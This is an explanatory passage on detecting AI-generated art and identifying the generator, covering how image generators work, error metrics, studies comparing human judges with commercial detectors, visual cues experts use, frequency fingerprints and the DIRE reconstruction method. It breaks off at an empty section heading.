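# Detecting AI-generated art and identifying the model that made it

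## What is being detected and how image generators work

Detecting AI-generated art means deciding whether an image generator or a person made a picture. A generator is a trained model that produces images, usually from a text prompt, and a picture is synthetic if a generator produced its visible content. A related task, attribution, is naming the generator, such as Midjourney or a particular version of Stable Diffusion. People attempt both tasks by eye, from the records that accompany a file, and with classifiers, which are programs that convert the pixels into a score. The need for both grew quickly. Stable Diffusion became publicly available in mid-to-late 2022, and text-to-image models had tens of millions of users by 2024, according to Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*.

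### Detection and attribution

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won at the 2022 Colorado State Fair and drew national press coverage, can illustrate the tasks. Its origin is not in dispute, because Allen has said that Midjourney generated the underlying image. Detection means determining only whether a picture is synthetic or human-made. This one is synthetic, with some qualifications about Allen's later edits.

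*Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a paper on synthetic faces, defines closed-set attribution as assigning an image to one of a list of known generators, on the assumption that one of them made it. If the list is Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, the right answer for Allen's picture is Midjourney. If Midjourney is missing from the list, the classifier will wrongly name another generator. Commercial services also use fixed lists. The detection company Hive advertised a pool of nine generators when Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) tested its product in *Organic or Diffused*.

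Open-set attribution also allows the answer "none of the known generators". In *Face-trace* (2026), also about faces, the classifier scores how badly a picture fits the known generators. It names one of them if the score is below a limit and otherwise rejects the picture as unknown. If Midjourney is not among the known generators, rejection would be the correct output for Allen's picture, although it would not identify Midjourney as the source. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) explains that this extra answer is needed in practice because developers keep releasing new generators.

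According to *Proto-LeakNet*, researchers often conflate the two settings. High closed-set accuracy does not show how well a classifier handles pictures from generators off the list, or human-made pictures, since the formal definitions assume every picture is synthetic. A closed-set classifier given a real watercolour will assign it to one of the listed generators. Detection therefore has to come first, or "human-made" has to be one of the possible answers.

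The art press also uses "attribution" to mean connecting a synthetic picture to specific source material, which identifying the generator does not do. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reports on a framework by two MIT researchers for the difficulty of making that connection.

### Who needs an answer

Buyers often pay more for human art, and many competitions and publishers restrict synthetic work. Ha and colleagues say that developers of generators also have a reason to detect synthetic images, because models trained only on the output of other models deteriorate. Copyright offices have a legal reason to ask whether a work is AI-generated, and Allen's picture is a well-documented example.

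Allen applied for US copyright registration in September 2022 without disclosing that he had used AI, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The US Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the examiner knew about the use of Midjourney from publicity, not from any analysis of the image, and asked for the prompts. Allen declined to provide them but described their general type and said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. The Office offered to register Allen's own additions if he would disclaim the generated material. He refused, the Office rejected the application, and Allen sued. This account comes from one party's pleading, though its description of how the picture was made rests on Allen's own statements. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy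 the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) listed the case as still pending in late May 2026.

Artists suspected of using AI also need detection, to show that their work is not AI-generated. In 2023 the illustrator Rui Araizumi was accused of selling AI-generated work after posting pictures in an unfamiliar style. Araizumi replied with videos and screenshots of the layered work files, according to Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art, proves claims false* (2023). Willison (2024) reposted a complaint from another artist, with decades of practice, whose work "some 'detection site'" had labelled as AI-generated. A signature is poor evidence either way, because ChatGPT has put real cartoonists' names on fake New Yorker cartoons, according to May's *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (2026).

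### How generators produce pictures

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs a score for how likely each is to be real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its images get higher scores. After training, the generator alone produces a picture in a single pass. Thakur and colleagues date the main period of GAN art to 2017–2021, when models trained on collections such as WikiArt produced new paintings in established styles. A common fault was mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of pictures.

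Diffusion models, which took over from about 2021, build a picture in many steps. During training, a program mixes each training picture with random noise:

noisy picture = a × original picture + b × noise

As the noising proceeds, a falls towards 0 and b rises, until almost nothing of the original remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a numerical encoding of the caption, and training adjusts it to predict the noise (or an equivalent quantity). To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes part of that predicted noise, and repeats. Thakur and colleagues used 28 steps for each 768 × 768 picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which took about 3.2 seconds. They also fixed the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so that the same prompt and settings always produced the same picture.

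Running every denoising step on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion avoids this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses and restores pictures. The encoder reduces a picture to a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into pixels. Early versions of Stable Diffusion represented a 512 × 512 colour picture, which has 786,432 values, with a code of 16,384 values. Denoising happens entirely on the code, and the decoder runs once at the end. The same decoder therefore produces every pixel of the output, whatever the prompt. This is one way a generator can leave a fingerprint, an unintended statistical trace, in its pictures.

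The denoising network has also changed. In older latent diffusion models it was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages, enlarges it again, and passes fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A diffusion transformer instead cuts the latent code into small patches and, in each layer, updates every patch using information from all the others, so distant parts of the picture can affect each other directly. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a U-Net and 3.5 Medium has a diffusion transformer, which is why Thakur and colleagues chose the newer model to test detectors trained on the older kind. The two versions also have different text encoders and autoencoders, so a detector's failure on the newer one doesn't prove that the transformer caused it.

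Some generators fall outside these families. The one OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture as a sequence of pieces, each depending on the ones before it.

### What a convolutional network does with an image

Many detectors are convolutional networks. These networks process a picture as a grid of numbers, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. Their basic operation uses a filter, which is a small block of weights, often 3 × 3. The network places the filter over a patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and moves the filter one pixel along.

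A 3 × 3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right maps the vertical edges in a grey picture where dark changes to light from left to right. At each position, the filter multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight over it and adds the products. Where brightness is even, the sum is 0. Where the left column of pixels has brightness 40 and the right column 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 40) = 480. In a real network, training sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them, over many labelled pictures, to reduce the errors in the final output.

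A layer applies dozens or hundreds of filters and typically sets negative results to zero. The next layer runs its own filters over the resulting maps, so it responds to combinations such as corners or hatching. The network also shrinks the maps at intervals, so each later filter covers a larger part of the picture. At the end, it averages each map to one number. The resulting list is the embedding, which has 512 numbers in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. For detection, a last layer multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to give a total z. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts z into a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 2 gives about 0.88.

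A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so it can pick up a faint repeated texture wherever it occurs. Preparing the image for the network can destroy such a texture. Thakur and colleagues shrank all pictures to 224 × 224 pixels for their convolutional networks, which discards more than nine-tenths of the pixels in a 768 × 768 picture.

### Works of mixed human and AI origin

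Allen's picture is a mixed work. Allen described generating and enlarging the image with Midjourney, correcting details in Photoshop, and enlarging it again with Gigapixel AI. The US Copyright Office found that the Midjourney image "remains in substantial form" in the result. Copyright law can divide such a work into components and protect only the human ones. A detector that returns one score for a whole picture cannot do this, so whoever builds or uses it has to decide beforehand how to label mixed works.

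A synthetic picture that someone has painted over is best labelled synthetic as long as the generator's image still makes up most of what is visible. Ha and colleagues collected 40 such works, which they call hybrids, and found that human judges and automated detectors rated them much as they rated untouched synthetic pictures. All 40 came from people who had admitted using a generator. The result could well be different for more thorough repainting by someone with a reason to hide the generator's use.

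Partial filling is harder to label. If a person paints a figure and has a generator supply the sky, no single label describes the picture correctly. An accurate answer maps which areas are synthetic. Rules that require one verdict should state the criterion, because a competition that forbids all AI imagery would count any filled area, while a buyer might care only about the main subject. A work can also be mostly AI-generated with a part painted by hand. *Auburn lab remakes Baroque art on free A.I. trials* (Schrader, 2026) reports that an Auburn University lab used AI tools to remake Baroque art from the Palazzo Chigi, but a student painted the Chigi family crest by hand because the software could not recreate it.

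AI enlargement computes new pixels for a picture whose composition already exists. An enlarged human work is best classed as human-made, with a note of the processing, and an enlarged synthetic picture is still synthetic. Ha and colleagues ran 70 human-made photographs through an AI upscaler at its baseline setting and found that the ratings stayed close to those for unprocessed human art. This finding may not apply to a painting if the upscaler invents brushwork.

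A hand-painted copy of an AI-generated picture has a synthetic design, even though a person painted it. A photograph of the canvas records paint and camera noise, and its pixels did not come from a generator's decoder, so pixel statistics are of little use. Mistakes in the design, such as a hand that joins the wrong arm, can survive the copying. Preparatory sketches or the synthetic original would be better evidence of where the design came from.

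### Measuring a detector's errors

Most detectors give each picture a score, and pictures whose scores reach a threshold count as synthetic. The table shows invented results for one detector at two thresholds, using 100 human-made and 100 synthetic pictures.

| Threshold | Human-made pictures called synthetic | Synthetic pictures called human-made | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
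|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 5% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 1 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 1% | 35% | 82% |

The false positive rate is the share of human-made pictures that the detector wrongly calls synthetic. People make the same error by eye. *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (John, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an X user posted a genuine Monet as an AI imitation and got thousands of replies pointing out its supposed machine-made flaws. The false negative rate is the share of synthetic pictures that the detector wrongly calls human-made. The chance that a flagged picture is synthetic depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of synthetic pictures in the collection.

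Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on each group, so at the lower threshold it is (95% + 80%) / 2 = 87.5%. It can differ from ordinary accuracy when the groups are different sizes. On 1,000 human-made and 100 synthetic pictures, a useless detector that calls everything human-made has an accuracy of 91% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Raising the threshold in the table means four fewer human artists are falsely accused, but 15 more synthetic pictures are missed. Which setting is better depends on the use. Thakur and colleagues suggest that fraud screening may accept more false positives to catch more synthetic pictures, whereas art authentication may require a very low false positive rate. Some evaluations also exclude uncertain scores. Ha and colleagues treated scores below 40% as human-made and above 60% as synthetic, and left those in between out of their error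 rates. Error rates calculated this way describe only the pictures on which the detector gave a definite answer.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores separate the two groups, without reference to any threshold. It is the chance that a random synthetic picture scores higher than a random human-made one. The 200 pictures in the example form 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and if the synthetic picture scores higher in 9,400 of them, the AUC is 0.94. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still give wrong verdicts. If all human-made pictures score below 0.2 and all pictures from a new generator score between 0.3 and 0.4, the AUC is 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every synthetic picture.

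## Judging a picture by eye, compared with commercial detectors

People without art training do little better than guessing at telling AI-generated pictures from human-made ones. Professional artists do considerably better, and in 2024 the best commercial detector did better still. Ha and colleagues at the University of Chicago compared all of them on the same collection of art. The final version of their study appeared in October 2024, so it covers generators that newer models have since replaced.

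### The 2024 Chicago study

Fifty-three artists supplied 280 works, 40 in each of seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil and acrylic, photography, sketch and watercolour. The team ran a captioning program on ten human works in each style and used the captions as prompts, adding the name of the style where necessary. They gave the prompts to five generators: DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and versions of SDXL that users had adapted to particular styles and shared on CivitAI. This produced 350 synthetic pictures. The team cropped signatures out of the human works and made the works square, because a signature or an unusual shape could have revealed which pictures people had made.

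The judges were 177 crowdworkers, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 professional artists who the researchers knew had experience identifying AI images. Each person saw 20 random pictures and rated each on a five-point scale from confidently human to confidently AI-generated. The researchers discarded answers about pictures a person had seen before and left "not sure" answers out of the error rates.

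Three of the five detectors, Hive, Optic and Illuminarty, were commercial services. The other two, DIRE and DE-FAKE, came from academic research. DIRE runs a picture forwards and backwards through a diffusion model and measures how much the picture changes, while DE-FAKE classifies embeddings. The table gives the published results on unaltered pictures, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two error rates.

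| Judge | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 59.23% | 40.81% | 40.75% | 59.2% |
| Professional artists | 75.32% | 23.53% | 25.37% | 75.6% |
| Expert artists | 83.00% | 20.78% | 14.63% | 82.3% |
| Hive | 98.03% | 0.00% | 3.17% | 98.4% |
| Optic | 90.67% | 24.47% | 1.15% | 87.2% |
| Illuminarty | 72.65% | 67.40% | 4.69% | 64.0% |
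| DE-FAKE | 50.32% | 41.79% | 56.00% | 51.1% |
| DIRE, version with highest accuracy | 55.40% | 99.29% | 0.86% | 49.9% |
| DIRE, version with fewest false positives | 51.59% | 25.36% | 66.86% | 53.9% |

Hive was the only detector that never labeled a human work synthetic. Its percentages correspond to 11 misses among 347 synthetic pictures and no errors on 210 of the 280 human works. This doesn't establish that Hive never flags human art, because a detector that wrongly flags about 1.4% of human works would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on 210.

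The other commercial services caught nearly all the synthetic pictures but also flagged many human ones. Illuminarty labeled two-thirds of the human works synthetic. Its ordinary accuracy looks good mainly because the collection contained more synthetic pictures than human ones. Its balanced accuracy is only about five points higher than the crowdworkers'.

The academic detectors barely worked on art. Ha and colleagues tested six published versions of DIRE, trained on pictures of bedrooms, faces and general photographs, and five of them labelled almost every human work synthetic. The team trained its own version of DE-FAKE on SDXL pictures made from captions of everyday photographs. It scored 92% on similar pictures and about 50% on SDXL pictures made from the art prompts. The team concluded that the detectors had been trained on the wrong kind of picture, and suggested that Hive did best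 because it had the most training data.

The professional artists chose to take part and may have been more interested in spotting AI than artists in general, so their results may not be typical. The experts' percentages come from only 200 definite answers, with 16 errors on 77 human works and 18 on 123 synthetic ones. Their lead over the other professionals is believable, but its size is uncertain.

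### Differences by style and generator

Professional artists were most accurate on cartoon (82%), fantasy (82%) and anime (79%). They scored 76% on photography, 71% on watercolour, 70% on sketches and 66% on oil and acrylic. General users ranged from 55% on sketches to 64% on cartoons. Ha and colleagues suggest that non-artists see digital styles more often and so know better what to expect. General users scored only 57% on anime, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Style made no notable difference to the automated detectors.

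The generator mattered to both people and detectors. The next table shows the share of each generator's pictures that each judge correctly called synthetic.

| Judge | CivitAI models | SDXL | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney v6 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 66.8% | 67.6% | 60.6% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Professional artists | 83.6% | 84.4% | 67.6% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Expert artists | 90.3% | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
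| Hive | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Optic | 100% | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Illuminarty | 94.0% | 98.4% | 100% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

Pictures from SDXL and its CivitAI adaptations were the easiest for all three groups of people to detect, so adapting a model to an art style did little to disguise its output. Midjourney v6 was the hardest for the professionals. Firefly, the newest of the major generators at the time, was the hardest for both Hive and the experts. Ha and colleagues think that Hive had seen too few Firefly pictures in training, and that the experts had grown used to the faults of more popular generators. The explanation for the experts is based on 23 of their answers about Firefly, of which 8 were wrong.

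### What expert artists look for

The professional artists mostly looked for inconsistencies. On anime pictures they mentioned hands, hair, eyes and lines, and on fantasy pictures they noticed armour or symbols that should have been symmetrical but weren't. The experts also objected to pictures that looked too clean or had detail spread evenly everywhere. Ha and colleagues then showed the experts the six synthetic pictures that had fooled the other professionals most often, and asked how they would identify them. The experts' answers fall into four groups.

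- **Consistency of medium.** Artists usually keep to one medium in a picture. One synthetic sketch combined the look of pencil and charcoal, which left an odd halo, and some of its lines resembled neither. In a painting with loose, messy brushwork, a perfectly round moon looked like digital art.
- **Intention in details.** A trained artist decides how light falls in the eyes and which way the hair runs. In one portrait the reflections in the two eyes did not match, and the ends of the hair flowed against the rest. In another, strands floated behind the neck, and the fringe met the eyebrow in a way that an artist would normally avoid.
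- **Physical limits of paint.** Watercolour is transparent and bleeds after each stroke. One picture had white marks over dark quills, which transparent paint cannot produce, and surfaces too smooth for paint on paper.
- **Knowledge of the subject and technique.** Watercolourists work from light to dark and leave paper bare for the whites. In one picture a white highlight sat on top of an area that was already dark, and the water spread in the wrong pattern.

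A digital artist who tested an early version of another quiz gave a similar account of a picture of a ruined gateway, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The gateway's ornaments suggested worn Egyptian painting but did not depict anything. Its matching discs differed in size and colour, and only one of its two columns had a door. She said human artists tend to leave a detail vague when they haven't worked it out.

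These explanations are useful for examining a picture, but they don't measure how reliable each cue is, because the experts in the Chicago study were explaining pictures that the researchers had already identified as synthetic. Human artists can also break the rules. An artist can easily paint white over dark watercolour with gouache, an opaque paint, or with a digital brush, so the watercolour cues work only when the picture is supposed to be pure watercolour on paper.

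### How human mistakes led to false positives

The experts wrongly called about one in five human works AI-generated. When Ha and colleagues showed them their results, many were frustrated by these errors. They had often noticed a real flaw, but the artist had made it through inexperience or inattention. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, the latch in the window's shadow was slightly out of line with the latch on the window. The experts attributed the mismatch to a generator, but it was the artist's oversight.

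A flaw is evidence of a generator only to the extent that generators make it more often than people do. Searching harder for flaws catches more synthetic pictures, but it also finds more human mistakes. Beginners' work would probably be mistaken for AI most often, and a single misplaced shadow may well be a painter's careless error.

People also mistake established painters' work for AI output. In the Astral Codex Ten quiz, 60% of people judged Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which has Greek lettering on a temple that looks like gibberish to English readers, to be AI-generated. A few people insisted that Savoldo's *The Mourning of Christ*, from around 1515, must be AI-generated because its anatomy was so poor.

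### Pairing an expert with a detector

Ha and colleagues also combined Hive with one expert per picture, using the more confident verdict when the two disagreed. On unaltered pictures, this lowered accuracy from 98.0% with Hive alone to 92.2%. It also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 8.1% and the false negative rate from 3.2% to 7.6%. Since Hive alone had no false positives, all of those in the combined result came from experts who were wrong and more confident than Hive.

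Pairing Hive with the experts helped on altered pictures. Alterations to synthetic pictures generally hurt the detectors' performance more than the experts'. On pictures processed with Glaze, a tool that adds faint changes to protect artists from style imitation, Hive scored 87.1%, the experts 84.9% and the pair 92.5%. The pair had the same false positive rate as Hive, 6.1%, but a lower false negative rate, 8.8% compared with 19.7%.

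Ha and colleagues recommend mixed teams in general, but their results support adding an expert only when there is reason to suspect that someone has tried to evade detection. If the picture is unaltered and the detector is as good as Hive was on this collection, the expert's confidence mostly adds errors. A different rule for settling disagreements, such as requiring stronger evidence to overturn a "human-made" verdict, might keep more of the benefit.

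### Other tests on art

In most smaller tests, untrained viewers score close to chance. For *ArtBrain*, Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) collected 50 responses to a quiz of 25 human paintings and 25 Stable Diffusion pictures, with a 20-minute limit. Accuracy was 53.8% in the results table and about 54% in the main text, but about 58% in the abstract. The abstract's figure is likely the simple average of the table's nine knowledge groups, which is 58.3%. Some of those groups contain only one person, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. The group sizes also add up to 54 rather than 50. The team's classifier, trained on pictures of the same kind, got 49 of the 50 right.

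Rammuni Silva and colleagues conclude that knowing AI art helps more than knowing human art. People with advanced knowledge of human art but little of AI art scored only 52% to 55%. But there were only four of them, and the top scorer, at 80%, claimed expert knowledge of human art as well as advanced knowledge of AI art.

Razak (2026), in *Distinguishing Human from Machine*, tested 33 high school art students on six human and six synthetic works. They were right 59.8% of the time overall but exactly 50% of the time on the synthetic works, which implies about 70% on the human ones. Taking an art class evidently did not give them the professionals' skill. Cunningham (2025), in *An eye for AI*, tested 406 US adults on five human works and five DALL-E 3 pictures of matching style, and they did better on the synthetic ones. They recognised 66% of the synthetic pictures but were right only 53.5%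 of the time overall, which implies about 41% on the human works. They often mistook human digital art for AI. *Exploring Human Perception of AI-Generated Artworks* (2024), a pilot study with 30 people, reported a higher accuracy of 70%.

Differences in the pictures probably explain much of this. Anyone who assumes that digital art is synthetic and oil painting is human will do well on some collections and badly on others. The Astral Codex Ten quiz, which more than 11,000 people took in autumn 2024, shows how strong that assumption is. If half the pictures in each group had been human-made, participants would have called 75% of the pictures in 19th-century styles human, but only 31% of the digital art. They judged the only human-made Impressionist picture, a Gauguin, to be AI-generated and all the other Impressionist pictures to be human.

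The quiz's organiser deliberately made it hard by choosing well-regarded human works and throwing out synthetic ones with garbled text or misshapen hands. The average score was 60.6%, professional artists averaged 66%, and five people got 49 out of 50. Ha and colleagues describe no such screening of their synthetic pictures, which may be one reason their professionals scored nine points higher. A seller who generates many pictures and offers only the best is doing the same kind of screening.

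### Mistaking appeal for a human hand

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Beauty Is Human*, October 2026) reanalysed that quiz and found that liking a picture was another source of error. After judging all 50 pictures, people named a favourite. They had called their favourites human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for other people judging the same pictures. The gap was still 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone.

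The gap was almost identical for synthetic favourites (21.8 points) and human ones (22.4 points). People were therefore more often right about human pictures they loved and more often wrong about synthetic pictures they loved. Synthetic pictures made up 55.6% of favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures, so appeal was no guide to whether a picture was synthetic. Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a synthetic favourite, and four-fifths of those believed a person had made it.

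The data can't show whether people credit a human because they like a picture, or like it because they believe a human made it. Participants named their favourites last, so they could have picked from the works they already thought were made by humans. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on poems in which participants gave their ratings first, but those ratings may still reflect unspoken guesses about the author. Either way, a feeling that a picture has soul should not count as evidence that a human made it.

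### Whether the visual cues still hold

Anatomical mistakes and garbled text are now weak signs of AI generation, because good generators make fewer of them and users can discard the failures. In the 2024 quiz, people who mainly looked for small errors such as bad hands scored 61.9%, and people who mainly looked at texture scored 62.3%, both barely above the average. Razak's students relied on distorted anatomy and overly smooth rendering, which were unreliable cues on high-quality synthetic art.

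Tests with newer generators have mostly used photographs or general images. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Das found that US adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people judge difficult Midjourney pictures and real photographs. Their overall accuracy was also 54%, and practice helped little. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, used a broader mix of images and reported 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgements.

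Portrait photographs are an exception. In a large online test described in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people judged real faces and synthetic counterparts made in July 2025, and were right about 85% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses the answers and reports 88.9% accuracy on pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4% on those from ChatGPT-4o. When asked what had guided them, 69% of participants chose a painting-like look, 65% texture and 43% the eyes. A general impression of the surface can therefore still help people recognise pictures from particular generators. But a painting-like look, the most popular cue, doesn't help with art, because paintings made by people have it too.

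Training may help people tell real images from synthetic ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that analysts judged images better after instruction, on a set of 47 real photographs and 50 synthetic images. Working together may also help. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) notes that most experiments test isolated people on fixed sets of pictures, whereas members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI examine pictures together.

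The experts' knowledge of paint is more likely to stay useful than counting fingers. Ha and colleagues predicted this in 2024, because generators learn from finished pictures, from which intention and technique are hard to learn. But the experts had already struggled with Firefly, the newest generator they faced. Someone examining a picture can still treat inconsistent media, impossible paint or meaningless ornament as reasons to investigate further. The absence of these faults is only weak evidence that a person made the picture, since a good generator or a selective user can avoid them.

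## Choosing which traces of generation to measure

Detectors can measure properties of a picture that people can't see. Most use one of three kinds of evidence: regular patterns in the pixels, how a picture changes when part of a generator rebuilds it, or an embedding from a large pretrained network. The choice affects which generators a detector can catch and which human works it wrongly flags. Most tests used photographs, so their results may not hold for art.

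### Pixel and frequency traces

Most generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full-size picture, and the enlargement leaves regular patterns. These patterns are clearest in the picture's spectrum, which the Fourier transform calculates by rewriting the pixels as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as hatching.

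A row of two pixels, (3, 1), has a transform with two entries, the sum 3 + 1 = 4 and the difference 3 − 1 = 2. The transform is therefore (4, 2). A common way to double the row's length is to insert a zero after each pixel, which gives (3, 0, 1, 0), and then fill the gaps with a filter. For four pixels, the transform multiplies the row by four sets of weights and adds up the products:

| Frequency | Weights | Sum | Result |
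|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, −i, −1, i | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, i, −1, −i | 3 − 1 | 2 |

The weights containing i, the square root of −1, multiply the zeros and drop out. The result, (4, 2, 4, 2), is the old spectrum repeated. Frequency 2, the fastest alternation that four pixels can hold, is now as strong as the overall brightness, although the original row contained no such detail.

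The filter that fills the gaps should remove this copy. For example, adding each pixel to its left neighbour turns (3, 0, 1, 0) into (3, 3, 1, 1), and the entry at frequency 2 becomes 3 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 0. In a generator, training sets the filter's weights but doesn't guarantee that they remove the copy. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) showed that the usual 3 × 3 filters are too small to correct such a wide band of frequencies in medium or large pictures. The output has too much high-frequency content if the generator inserts zeros, and too little if it uses interpolation, which fills the gaps with blends of neighbouring pixels.

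Early work on GANs supports this explanation. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) found bright blobs at a quarter and three-quarters of the width and height of a synthetic face's spectrum, and attributed them to two successive enlargements. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) compared three versions of one GAN trained with different enlargement methods, and found that larger smoothing filters produced smoother spectra. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) attributes the spectral discrepancies to the last enlargement, because earlier layers work on grids too coarse to represent the highest frequencies.

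Diffusion images also have traces, but the pattern differs from that in GAN images. In *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared average spectra and found vertical stripes for ProGAN, an older GAN, and isolated bright spots for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The decoder in a latent diffusion model still has to enlarge the latent code, eightfold in each direction in Stable Diffusion, and uses learned filters to do so.

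### The idea of a fingerprint

Stripes and spots like these are fingerprints. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a synthetic picture's spectrum, on a logarithmic scale, as a sum:

spectrum of a picture from generator k ≈ natural spectrum + fingerprint of k

The natural spectrum is the smooth fall in strength from low to high frequencies that is typical of real images. In a single picture, the subject matter can hide the fingerprint. Averaging the spectra of many pictures from one generator makes the fingerprint visible, because it stays the same while the subjects vary. If the variation is random, averaging 100 pictures reduces it to a tenth. Subtracting the average spectrum of real pictures then leaves an estimate of the fingerprint. This estimate can also help identify the generator (see the section on known generators).

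Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the fingerprints of different generators occupy different frequencies. If they do, the absolute difference between two generators' spectra should equal the sum of their absolute differences from real pictures. For example, if one fingerprint has strength 5 at some frequency and the other has strength 0, the difference and the sum are both 5. If the strengths are 5 and 3, the difference is 2 but the sum is 8. Across eight pairs of sources, the correlation between predicted and observed values averaged 0.874 and ranged from 0.783 to 0.989. This is weaker support than it seems, because two fingerprints that occupy the same frequency also pass the test if their strengths have opposite signs, such as 5 and −3.

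A detector can also use a much simpler summary. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlopeGuard*, fit a straight line to the spectrum and keep only its slope:

slope = Σ (r − mean r)(L − mean L) / Σ (r − mean r)²

Here r is the frequency, L is the logarithm of the strength at that frequency, and the sums cover a chosen band. A steeper downward slope means weaker fine detail. Fu and colleagues compared 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic images for each of eight generators. The slopes differed between real and synthetic images, but the differences varied by generator and the groups overlapped, so no single threshold would work for all eight generators.

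Colour is another possible trace. *Chroma Clues* (2026) examines colour statistics because a common measure of error in generator training is more sensitive to brightness than to colour. Mistakes in colour may therefore survive training more easily.

Frequency measurements are quick and don't require access to the generator. But shrinking a picture discards its highest frequencies, and JPEG compression alters them. Human-made images can also contain regular patterns. A scanned print has halftone dots, a close photograph of a canvas can show its weave, and enlarging a drawing with ordinary software leaves interpolation traces. A detector for art therefore needs human-made examples of all these, or it may learn to classify any image with a regular pattern as synthetic.

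### Reconstruction with a whole diffusion model

Reconstruction methods rest on the assumption that a generator can reproduce its own pictures more accurately than other pictures. DIRE, which barely worked on art in the Chicago study, is the best-known early example. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, calculate it in three steps:

1. **Inversion.** Run the diffusion model's sampling procedure in reverse, so that the picture x gradually turns into noise, I(x).
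2. **Reconstruction.** Run the ordinary denoising procedure from that noise to get a new picture, R(I(x)).
3. **Comparison.** Subtract the new picture from the original, pixel by pixel, and ignore the sign.

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

If a pixel with brightness 120 comes back as 118, its error is 2. The errors for all the pixels form an error image. Wang, Bao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to classify these error images as real or synthetic. They produced the error images in 20 steps with a diffusion model trained on bedroom photographs. Extracting each error image takes more than two seconds, according to *LaRE²* (2024), which proposes a method eight times faster.

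The weak point is the choice of reconstructing diffusion model. Thakur and colleagues describe DIRE as effective even on unseen diffusion models, because it depends on the diffusion process rather than on particular visual faults. *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) tested this directly and reports the opposite. With Stable Diffusion 1 as the reconstructing model, pictures from the diffusion model ADM and from BigGAN, a GAN, had larger errors than real pictures. A detector that treats small errors as a sign of generation would mistake both groups for real pictures.

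DIRE's strong early results may also have come from a shortcut. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) ran the published code on new pictures, and it classified almost all of them, including the real ones, as synthetic. They suspect that the original team stored the error images of real pictures as JPEG files and those of synthetic pictures as lossless PNG files. The classifier could then have learned to recognise JPEG compression.

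### Reconstruction with an autoencoder

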